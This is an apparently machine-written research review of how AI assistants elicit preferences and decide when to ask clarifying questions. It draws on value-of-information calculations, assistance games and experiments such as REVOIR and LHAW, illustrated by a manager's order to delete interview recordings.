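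Schnabel and colleagues used these patterns to design a short questionnaire for new users of a recommendation service. The questionnaire produced more accurate recommendations than several traditional methods, with similar or less effort. This result supports asking about lasting interests, at least when the later choices are of the same kind.

One lasting preference may still be a poor guide to another. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) analysed people's reasons for preferring one screen design to another, and found that a preference on one point, such as light or dark themes, gave only partial information about a person's wider tastes. An assistant that remembers the manager's reason should therefore also remember which files it applied to, and not conclude that the manager always deletes things to save space.

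### Climbing from a detail to a goal

Consumer researchers have long used a technique called laddering to get from details to reasons. *Modelling the level of adoption of analytical tools* (2016), which follows a method Reynolds and Gutman published in 1988, describes it as a one-to-one interview that moves from concrete elements to abstract ones. The interviewer starts with a feature the person cares about, asks why it matters, and then asks why that answer matters. The top of the ladder is a value or goal. According to *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), the interviewer knows they have reached it when there are no more why-questions to ask.

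Some people can't say why something matters to them. *Influence of personal values and the adoption of analytical tools* (2016) lists other ways to find out, such as asking the person to recall a particular occasion or to imagine doing without the product.

An assistant usually needs only the most immediate reason for an instruction. Suppose a manager wants recordings deleted to free up space, wants the space for next week's interviews, and wants the interviews to improve the product. Knowing the first reason is enough for the assistant to decide what to do with the backups. Knowing only that the manager wants to improve the product wouldn't help, because that reason would fit almost any instruction the manager might give.

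Language models can conduct these interviews but sometimes stop too soon. In *LadderTeam*, Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026) had four models interview a scripted user who had complained vaguely about a piece of software. The user repeated an unhelpful answer when the model asked a generic question, and moved to the next answer only when a question built on the user's own words. Of 216 interviews, 99.1% ran to completion, but only 81.0% reached the answer at the end of the script. In the interviews that fell short, the model had typically accepted an intermediate answer as the final one.

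The method that relied most on asking "why?" did worst. Models that used "5 Whys", which repeatedly asks for the cause behind the last answer, reached the final answer in 52 of 72 interviews, compared with 64 of 72 for models that went from a feature to its consequence and then to a concrete requirement. Aithal and colleagues say that the "5 Whys" models accepted short causal answers as the root cause. These figures also don't account for users getting tired of being asked, one of the main problems with asking why five times, because the users were scripted.

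Software engineers have a related practice, goal-oriented requirements engineering, which Feldt and Coppola (2024), in *Semantic API Alignment*, trace to a 2001 paper by van Lamsweerde. The engineers draw a customer's goals as a network, with abstract goals at the top and concrete ones at the bottom. Asking why a task is needed leads up to the goal it serves, and asking how to achieve a goal leads down to the tasks that would do so. The network also shows whether a goal needs all of the goals below it or just one of them. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) mentions a view in the field that goals are the rationale for requirements.

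Asking why an instruction was given helps an assistant find the goal, and asking how to achieve that goal is at least as useful. Suppose an assistant is told to "delete the recordings" and learns that the goal is to "keep nothing from people who have withdrawn consent". It can then work out that the backups, the transcripts and the clip also have to be deleted. If the goal is instead to free up space, deleting the recordings is only one of several options that would work.

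Language models can draft such networks from interview transcripts. The method in *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) also adds a few goals that the customer never mentioned, which it infers from what several stated goals have in common. But in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026), one of the researchers checked 15 networks drawn by a language model and found 82% of the links between goals accurate. An assistant that relies on a wrong link could delete the wrong file even if it knows the manager's reason.

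### How language models find out what people want

The first experiments on preference elicitation with language models, from 2023 and 2024, used GPT-4, so their scores are out of date, but later work builds on their methods. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, or GATE. GPT-4 asked a person questions for five minutes, writing each one based on a short description of the subject and the conversation so far. It then used the conversation to predict the person's decisions about new cases.

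The 388 participants had to say which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some judged examples that GPT-4 had made up, some answered its yes-or-no questions, some answered its open-ended questions, and others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the paragraph in six of ten comparisons, and people generally found answering them no more demanding than writing the paragraph.

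Some of the open-ended questions asked for reasons, such as why a person's hobbies appealed to them. But participants also gave reasons without being asked. One was asked whether it was ethical to steal bread for a starving child, and said yes, because the theft was to help a child in need. The experiment therefore can't show what asking for reasons contributed.

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added an explicit record of what the program believed about the person. Their system, OPEN, worked as follows:

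1. GPT-4 listed ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discussed science, and ranked them.
2. The program used the ranking to set its initial beliefs about how much weight the person gave each feature.
3. It chose the pair of options whose comparison should teach it most (a calculation that the next section explains).
4. GPT-4 turned the pair into an ordinary question with two example articles.
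5. The program updated the weights after each answer and used them to predict later choices.

The prediction starts by giving each article a score u, which adds up the weights w of the features f it has:

u(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w₁₀f₁₀(x)

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

In a test of OPEN, about 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of newspaper articles. OPEN predicted their choices better than GPT-4 did by itself. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions led to far better predictions than either kind of paired comparison, which suggests that free answers contained information that choices between pairs didn't.

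A weight shows how much somebody cares about science articles, but not whether they are a teacher looking for material or a patient looking for a treatment. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to capturing purposes, with a method that keeps a list of possible goals in plain language. In its example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", later wants a vanilla cake for 12, and then rules out dairy.

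After each exchange, their method, GOOD, has a language model propose new goals, including ones the person has only implied, and remove unlikely ones. One version then has the model compare the goals in pairs and say which is more likely, given the conversation. A goal gets two points for each win and one for a tie between likely goals. The program acts on goals that win consistently and can ask more about the others. (An earlier version, in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), had a language model play a person with a given goal, to estimate how likely that person would be to say what the user had said.)

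In a small test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise method always ranked the right answer first when it was among 20 candidates, while simpler prompts did so 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, the pairwise method was right 33% of the time, about the same as the others. Comparing purposes carefully would therefore help an assistant that has thought of both a full drive and withdrawn consent as possible reasons, but not one that has thought only of the drive.

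In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to question people before a research agent starts a long report. They had a language model make 50 detailed requests vaguer. The removed details became hidden wishes for the trained model to discover, along with others taken from the criteria for grading the reports. A language model then arranged the wishes as branching questions with two or three answers each, which produced 371 practice conversations.

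Training rewarded the model for asking one thing at a time and for questions that resembled one of the hidden wishes. Training for the final version also used a simulated user and penalised repetition and irrelevant questions. On 50 new requests, with nine questions each, the final version scored 36% and 27% on two measures of how well its questions matched the hidden wishes. The next best method scored 21% and 18%, and OpenAI's built-in clarification step scored 11% and 7%.

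The reports also improved: with OpenAI's research agent, the average overall score rose from 36.6 without questions to 44.9 with them. Some of this gain comes from the test's design, because the simulated user's wishes were partly drawn from the grading criteria. But the agent's personalisation score also rose, from 5.3 to 6.1, on a separate benchmark that uses profiles of real people.

Luo and colleagues tell their model to look for missing context such as the user's goal, but the questions they show are mostly about focus and scope. For a report on how certain firms use AI, one question is whether the user cares more about the firms' market offerings or their internal strategy, and others are about investments, products and staff training. Someone preparing for a job interview at one of the firms would answer differently from someone choosing a supplier. Asking what the report was for might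 have made several of these questions unnecessary, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Reasons compared with choices and details

No published study seems to have compared whether an assistant better does what a person wants after asking for the purpose of an instruction or after asking for details. A few studies have tested parts of the idea.

*Feature-oriented vs. Needs-oriented Product Access for Non-Expert Online Shoppers*, a study by Felix, Niederberger and colleagues from the early days of online shopping, makes perhaps the most direct comparison. Twenty people who knew little about digital cameras answered ten questions about how they would use one and ten about the features they wanted, in one order or the other. After each set, a program recommended three cameras. The researchers expected the questions about use to work much better, since a beginner knows what photos they want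 to take but not how many megapixels that requires.

Eighteen of the 20 participants recommended the questions about use for beginners, but 12 thought the questions about features had given them better results, while six preferred the results of the questions about use. Nobody measured whether the cameras suited the participants, and they may have been wrong about which results were better. Some struggled with the technical questions and still said they preferred them, and Felix and colleagues suspect that advertising had taught people to shop by feature.

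The manager may be in the same position as these shoppers. Someone who doesn't know what the company's backups contain can't sensibly answer "Should the backups go too?", but can say that people have withdrawn their consent.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a program learned from three kinds of feedback. In the study, 36 people compared pairs of imaginary mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour and smell. One group only chose the better mushroom, a second also compared the features one by one, and a third did both and described which features mattered. The program learned most from the third group, especially when only a few features mattered, and that group didn't take significantly longer than the first.

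These reasons were unusually reliable because the researchers had told participants how to calculate a mushroom's tastiness. They were also limited, since "because of its colour" identifies the feature behind a choice but not what the mushroom is for.

A more detailed reason isn't always better. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) added written reasons to the examples used to teach a language model people's preferences. The model needed fewer examples when the reasons were general than when they were detailed, and irrelevant reasons made it learn worse. For an assistant, "We're out of space" may be a more useful reason than the full history of the shared drive.

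### When a stated reason misleads

The best-known objection to asking for reasons is that people often don't know why they do things. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued this in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the position of the stockings when explaining their choice.

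Studies of preference elicitation provide some similar evidence. Handa and colleagues had people rank the ten features by importance, and the rankings predicted their choices of articles poorly. This was partly because rankings don't show how much more one feature matters than another. The program's own predictions also got worse without its exact weights. In Li and colleagues' GATE experiment, one person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

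The objection is stronger for tastes than for purposes. The shoppers had to explain what had caused a preference, and they couldn't observe the cause. The manager has to say what the deletion is for, and someone who has just read a letter withdrawing consent knows that. But a manager passing on an order from the legal department may not know the purpose, and may offer a plausible one instead of saying so.

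Reasons can also take longer to give than choices. In *DesignPref* (2025), 13 designers each spent about three hours writing short reasons for preferring one design to another. They wrote 1,378 in total, at a little under two minutes per reason. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, which seems to describe the same exercise, reports that people kept 92.7% of their earlier choices while explaining them. The manager could type "we're out of space" in a few seconds, but explaining a dispute with an interviewee would take longer than saying yes or no to the backups.

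A true reason can still mislead an assistant that assumes it is complete. Peng and colleagues' method assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention is irrelevant to that choice. This assumption helps it learn quickly, and it works well when people mention everything that matters. But the manager might truthfully say that the drive is full and not think to add that one of the interviewees has withdrawn consent. The assistant would then keep that person's backups and transcript with more confidence than if it had never asked. If it first says "Then I'll keep all the backups and transcripts", the manager may remember that the interviewee withdrew consent.

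## Working out whether an answer is worth the question

The value of an answer depends on how likely it is to change what the assistant does and how much that change would improve the result. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate this, which is known as the value of information. Several research groups have since applied it to assistants built on language models.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the standard definition. The assistant has a belief b, which gives each possible intent θ a probability b(θ), and a score U(θ, a) for how well each action a would serve that intent. If it acts now, the best result it can expect is

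V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If it asks question q first, it will receive answer y with some probability p(y), revise its belief to b_y and choose the best action for the revised belief. The value of the question is the difference:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant should ask if this value is greater than the burden of asking, measured on the same scale as the scores. The value is zero if every possible answer would lead to the same action. It can't be negative for an assistant that reasons correctly and gets truthful answers, because the assistant could always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do.

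### The manager's order in numbers

Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the manager wants to free up space and a 20% chance that interviewees have withdrawn consent. It can either delete only the recordings or delete every copy. The scores below are invented, but they reflect that destroying backups the company needs is worse than leaving some files behind.

| What the assistant deletes | Score if the drive is full (80%) | Score if consent is withdrawn (20%) | Expected score |
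|---|---|---|---|
| Only the recordings | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Every copy | −40 | 10 | −30 |

Without asking, the assistant's best choice is to delete only the recordings, which has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If the manager gives the reason, the assistant can choose the right action in either case and score 10. The answer therefore adds 6 points, and the assistant should ask unless asking loses more than that.

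The score of −20 assumes that nobody catches the mistake. If the assistant states its assumption when it reports back, the manager can correct the mistake the same afternoon. Suppose the mistake then scores 8. Deleting only the recordings is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, so getting the answer first would add only 0.4, and most of the reason for asking is gone.

The answer is also worth less if withdrawn consent is very unlikely. If the chance is 2% and the score is the original −20, acting now is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4, and the answer is worth 0.6.

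More generally, if p is the probability that consent was withdrawn and the mistake is serious, the answer is worth 30p points. This holds up to p = 62.5%, above which deleting every copy scores better on average and the value of the answer falls again. If asking a question loses 1 point, the assistant should ask whenever p is above about 3%, so it can have good reason to ask about a purpose it thinks unlikely. If the mistake scored −200, the threshold would drop to about 0.5%. Misjudging how bad a mistake would be can therefore lead the assistant as far wrong as misjudging its probability.

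These figures assume that the manager gives the full reason. Suppose that, when interviewees have withdrawn consent, the manager mentions it only three times out of four and otherwise just says that the drive is full. Even after asking, the assistant would leave the backups behind in 5% of all cases, and the answer would be worth 4.5 points instead of 6.

### Information that changes nothing

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty. It is the entropy of the assistant's belief now, minus the average entropy after the answer:

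EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y) H(b_y)

Handa and colleagues' program used this calculation to choose which pairs of articles to show people. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise values an agent's questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. In the manager's case, a full answer removes all doubt about which of the two purposes applies, so the information gain equals the entropy of an 80–20 split, or 0.72 bits.

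| Situation | Worth of acting now | Worth of acting after the answer | Value of the answer | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent withdrawn with probability 20%, costly mistake | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.72 bits |
| Same probability, mistake easy to correct | 9.6 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.72 bits |
| Probability 2%, costly mistake | 9.4 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.14 bits |

The answer carries the same amount of information in the first two situations, but is worth fifteen times as much in the first. In the third, it carries about a fifth as much information as in the second but is worth more. Expected information gain depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't measure the consequences of the assistant being wrong.

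A question can be highly informative and still not be worth asking. For example, the assistant may have no idea whether the manager heard about the full drive from the IT department or from a warning on the screen. The answer would provide one bit of information, the most that a question with two possible answers can provide, but it would make no difference to the deletion.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show that the value of information equals the expected information gain when asking carries no penalty and the assistant's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true intent. That score measures how well the assistant predicts the manager's intent, but the manager cares about whether it deletes the right files.

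Dong and colleagues tested whether considering the stakes helps a language model decide when to ask. In one task, the model used yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct answer scored 1. In another, it had to pick a patient's illness out of 15, and a correct answer scored 10. The penalty for each question was the same in both. In a medical example, the model that calculated the value of each question kept asking for several rounds after a model with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

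Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. It did badly when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in the guessing tasks, the method scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05 per question, but only 1.38 against 2.28 when it was 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 a model would have scored by never asking. The model presumably overestimated what its questions would achieve. Its probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for illnesses, where the stakes were higher.

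### Sharing a goal that only one side knows

These calculations score actions by how well they serve the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expresses this idea mathematically as what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. If the robot learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get coffee for that person without coming to want coffee itself.

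Nobody has to program the robot to ask questions, because its reward depends on what the person wants. It gains by finding out, and the person gains by teaching it. In one example, a person makes two office items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ.

Someone with θ = 0.52 barely prefers paperclips. Alone, this person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began with no idea of θ would take them as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. A manager who adds "because people have withdrawn consent" to an order does something similar, using a few extra words that contribute nothing to the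 deletion itself.

The manager's actual order contains no such hint. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses what a robot can learn when it assumes that the person is just doing the task. If an action suits two goals equally well, the robot learns nothing about which one the person has. Likewise, if managers are as likely to give this order for one purpose as for the other, reading it leaves the assistant's 80% and 20% unchanged.

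A wrong initial belief can even leave the person unable to correct the robot. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, the person can communicate only by placing blocks. At one point, if the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it will build that shape whatever the person does next. Their solution is a robot that assumes the person chooses moves partly to be understood. An assistant that can talk has the easier option of asking, but it won't ask if it is already so sure of the purpose that the answer seems worthless.

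Assistance games are generally too hard to solve exactly, so early experiments were small. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that previous studies had around ten or fewer possible values for the person's reward, and describes an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### A wrong model of the person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and decides each time whether to obey. The robot doesn't know how much the person cares about each feature of its actions, and the person sometimes gives an order that isn't the best one for them. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action that best fits that estimate.

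If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if the person ever gives a bad order. This is the argument for acting on someone's purpose instead of their exact words.

Milli and colleagues then ran simulations in which the robot's model was wrong. A robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than blind obedience. It is therefore safer for an assistant to consider too many possible concerns, such as a retention rule that turns out not to apply, than to consider too few and miss one that matters, such as consent.

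The study also offers a way to detect when a robot's model is missing a feature. One type of robot follows a person's first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. If no preferences could explain many of the orders, the robot's model probably lacks a feature, and it should just obey. In the simulations, the robot obeyed its first ten orders and used them for this check. It then did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

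The manager's order would pass this check, since a full drive explains it. Obedience is also a poor fallback, because an assistant that does only what the manager ordered leaves the backups in place. The simulated robots could follow or override an order but could not ask about it.

### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the assistance game to conversations with a method called REVOIR, which needs no extra training. Before each turn, a language model estimates the quantities in the calculation. For ambiguous questions, REVOIR works like this:

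1. The model lists five hypotheses about what the user wants.
2. It rates how well each one fits the conversation, and the program turns the ratings into probabilities.
3. The model writes five possible clarifying questions.
4. For each question, it imagines what the user would answer under each hypothesis, revises its beliefs and drafts a reply.
5. It scores the drafts against the hypotheses, and the program subtracts the cost of the question and its answer.
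6. It also scores a reply written without asking. The program asks the best question only if asking scores higher.

The paper uses "value of information" to mean the expected total after the answer, not the improvement over acting now. For the manager's recordings, that would be 10 instead of 6. The decision is the same either way, because 10 minus the penalty for asking is more than the 4 expected from acting now whenever the penalty is less than 6.

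In this version of REVOIR, the penalty for a message depends only on its length. Messages within a set word budget incur no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1, the score for a perfect answer, at twice the budget. Ten short questions that fit within the budget are therefore penalized no more than one, which would be hard to justify when a busy manager has to answer them all.

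### Tests on ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several possible meanings. A simulated user had one meaning in mind and answered the assistant's questions, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. For comparison, the researchers built a version of REVOIR called REIGN, which looks for information gain instead of a better answer.

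With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, REVOIR scored 0.537 at the smallest word budget, with 1.9 questions per conversation, and 0.553 at the largest, with 5.6. REIGN scored 0.526 with 2.0 questions and 0.536 with 9.1. REIGN kept asking questions as long as the answers would reduce its uncertainty, whether or not they would improve its reply.

The differences are small, but the possible range was also narrow. The model scored 0.495 when it answered without asking, and 0.619 when the researchers showed it the correct answer and let it reply in its own words. ReAct, a simpler method in which the model writes a brief thought before each action, scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, and REVOIR did about equally well with the same number.

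REVOIR had a clearer advantage with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, where ReAct asked very few questions and gave less accurate answers. With GPT-5.4-mini, the methods based on uncertainty were almost as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

In another version of the test, the user could correct an unsatisfactory answer, and the assistant could try again. REVOIR therefore adds the expected benefit of a second attempt to the value of answering now. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of its leading hypothesis. For the manager's assistant, that chance would be 20%.

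With the small model, REVOIR then asked fewer questions at all seven word budgets, falling from 5.6 to 2.6 at the largest. Questions and corrections combined also fell at six of the seven budgets. REIGN asked about as many questions as before, and users also had to correct it.

Relying on corrections makes sense when the user can see the mistake. The simulated user could, because it checked every answer against what it had meant. REVOIR's estimate reflects only how doubtful the assistant is, not whether the user can notice an error.

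### More reasoning, fewer questions

Thinking for longer may not help a model work out when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers think the models used the extra effort to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they needed to ask.

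For factual questions, asking isn't always the best way to deal with ambiguity. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed actors from several versions. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalize length. The manager's assistant can't cover both possibilities this way, because it can't both keep the backups and delete them.

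### Tests in a simulated kitchen

The second test, ADAPT, is closer to the work an agent does. A simulated household robot makes breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, but the earlier methods could ask along the way. The table covers people whose preferences were not among the examples given to the model.

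| Method | Preferences met | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, a model trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, hypotheses are whole profiles | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, each preference has its own probability | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| The same, with example profiles of other people | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

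The best version of REVOIR met more preferences with two questions than a model that asked 22. But when each hypothesis was a complete profile of a person and the model had no examples, REVOIR did no better than ReAct. Giving each preference its own probability accounted for most of the improvement. So a good rule for when to ask is not enough if the assistant represents the possibilities badly.

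REVOIR's hypotheses are ordinary sentences, so one of them could be the reason for an instruction, such as "the drive is full." But neither ADAPT nor CondAmbigQA involved a clear instruction with an unknown purpose. The hidden preferences in ADAPT are details, and the hidden meanings in CondAmbigQA are readings of a question.

### Using the answer

A good question is little use to an assistant that can't act well on the answer. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* with a version of Battleship. One player searches an 8 × 8 grid for hidden ships, using up to 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions. A partner who sees the whole board answers the questions.

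Their program generates many boards that fit what the player knows to estimate what each question would reveal. It picks the most informative question, but asks it only if the expected chance of a hit afterwards, reduced by 5%, is still higher than the chance of a hit now. This is much like REVOIR's comparison, with the chance of a hit as the score and the 5% reduction as the penalty for waiting. The program also allows for the partner's mistakes. If one answer in ten is wrong, even the best yes-or-no question provides only 0.53 bits of information instead of 1.

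Better questions alone raised the targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.021 to 0.026 for two weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764, higher than the 0.716 GPT-5 scored by itself. Grand and colleagues suggest that the weaker models couldn't use what they learned to choose good moves. Similarly, the agents in *PersonaCUABench* often failed to meet a requirement even after asking about it.

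The better players also asked fewer questions. People and GPT-5 asked about 8 per game, compared with 14 or 15 for the weaker models, which tended to use up their questions at the start.

Battleship suits this kind of calculation because a program can generate possible boards from the rules, but there are no similar rules for generating a manager's possible reasons.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

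REVOIR and the Battleship program look only one question ahead, because planning further is much harder to compute. This can make an assistant ask the wrong question first. Suppose that asking the manager whether anyone has withdrawn consent touches on a private matter and carries a 3-point penalty, while asking whether the legal department requested the deletion carries a 1-point penalty. There is a 60% chance that the answer to the second question is "no", which would rule out withdrawn consent, while a "yes" would make it 50% likely.

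The question about the legal department is worth nothing by itself, because the assistant would delete only the recordings whichever answer it got. An assistant that looks one step ahead therefore asks the private question right away, for an expected 7 points after subtracting the penalty for asking. It would do better to ask about the legal department first and ask the private question only after a "yes", which is worth 10 − 1 − 0.4 × 3 = 7.8 points.

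These studies also assume how much a question burdens the user, rather than measuring it with real users. Asking may have drawbacks beyond time and effort, since *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who answer clarifying questions can become more willing to accept an answer that still has problems.

Another weakness is that REVOIR relies on simulated users. A language model simulates the user's answers, and its instructions describe a "brilliant laconic user" who packs as much information as possible into a few words. A manager who replies "because I want them gone" gives far less information, so REVOIR may overestimate how useful the answers to its questions will be. However, it kept most of its advantage in a test where the simulated user gave a dismissive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess", a fifth of the time.

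Nine people also checked the simulated user's judgement by reading conversations and saying whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with it in 72 of 89 cases, but accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected. Real users might therefore correct REVOIR less often than the simulated user did.

Other simulated users err in the opposite direction, by volunteering too much. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), one supplied a phone number before the agent had asked for it. A question has little value in a test if the user volunteers the answer anyway. The choice of simulated user also changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage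 points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026).

A purpose missing from the assistant's list is the most serious problem, because the omission can't be detected from the calculation. If the list includes only a full drive, the assistant expects 10 points whether it acts now or after the answer, so it concludes that asking is pointless. REVOIR can revise its list after each reply from the user, so it could add withdrawn consent once the manager mentioned it, but it would have to ask a question first to get that reply.

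REVOIR is also likely to undervalue open questions, because it simulates answers using only the hypotheses it already has. Dong and colleagues allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, to keep the calculation manageable.

A developer could assign some probability to purposes that aren't on the list. If the assistant allows a 5% chance of some other reason to delete every copy, and the scores stay the same, the answer is worth 1.5 points. That justifies asking when a question lowers the score by 1 point, but a 1% chance would not. The assistant has no obvious way to work out the right percentage from the order itself, but records of how often people gave unexpected reasons for similar orders would be a starting point.

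## The measured costs of asking and of misreading

The calculations for the manager's order used invented figures for the burden of a question and the harm of a misreading. Researchers have measured the burden mostly with real people searching or shopping online, and the harm mostly with agents working for simulated users.

### What questions cost the people who answer them

People will answer quite a few questions if answering seems to help them reach their goal. In an experiment in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people searched for a product by answering a system's questions about it. They answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and most continued until they reached the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful.

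Between 12% and 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for, so an assistant that treats every answer as certain will sometimes do worse because it asked.

Poor questions can also do harm. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that good questions improved people's web searches and their satisfaction, while poor and middling ones made things worse, so asking nothing may be better than asking one of those. For a later paper, *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 participants complete 241 searches, and studied the effects of questions over a whole search. In one task, people looked for information about the city of Bellevue, Washington. A good question was which Bellevue they meant, and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

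| Questions shown during the search | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Length of search | Correct results saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 90 seconds | 2.0 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 69 seconds | 1.9 |
| One after every query, at least one of them good | 3.32 | 109 seconds | 1.4 |

The differences in satisfaction are small, and the paper doesn't mark them as statistically significant, but they point the same way as the earlier study. Poor questions also seemed to affect how people behaved afterwards. People spent an average of 31 seconds on a results page with a good question if the previous question had also been good, but only 18 seconds if it had been poor.

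The people searching could ignore a question and carry on. They clicked on an answer to 63% of the good questions and only 26% of the poor ones. The manager can't ignore a question from an agent that has stopped work to wait for a reply, so a poor question from an agent probably does more harm than one shown during a search.

### People check less after answering

*Is That Clear?* measured a less obvious cost. In its experiment, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three replies, two of which broke a requirement that was on the screen the whole time.

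Only 17% of the people who were asked questions agreed that the questions took extra effort, and on average they rated them about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. They were also slightly more satisfied with the assistant than people who got no questions (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale). But they spent less time reviewing each reply (55 seconds against 81) and accepted more of the flawed replies unchanged (52% against 39%). They also accepted more of the correct replies (76% against 61%), so part of the difference was that the replies suited them better.

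People were most likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision they had just discussed. For example, the assistant asked whether they would install the lock themselves, then recommended one that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive, when they needed it installed within a week. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of replies with this kind of flaw, and 43% of replies where the flaw was in something the assistant hadn't asked about. The experiment can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of a reply tailored to the answer. Participants also didn't have to use the lock they accepted, and people may check more carefully when they do.

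A manager who has explained that interviewees withdrew their consent may likewise assume that the assistant has deleted the backups. If the assistant asks why, it should also report each copy it deleted.

None of these experiments interrupted people who were busy with something else. That is the manager's situation, and probably the most expensive one.

### What agents lose when information is missing

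*LHAW* measured how much worse agents perform when they don't ask about missing information. It took tasks that leading models could already do, removed one or two pieces of information from each instruction, and ran the agents again. It then let the agents question a simulated user, who knew the full instruction but answered only questions about what was missing. The table shows results for 100 tasks that involve calling outside tools. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

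| Model | Full instruction | Information removed | Information removed, agent can ask | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
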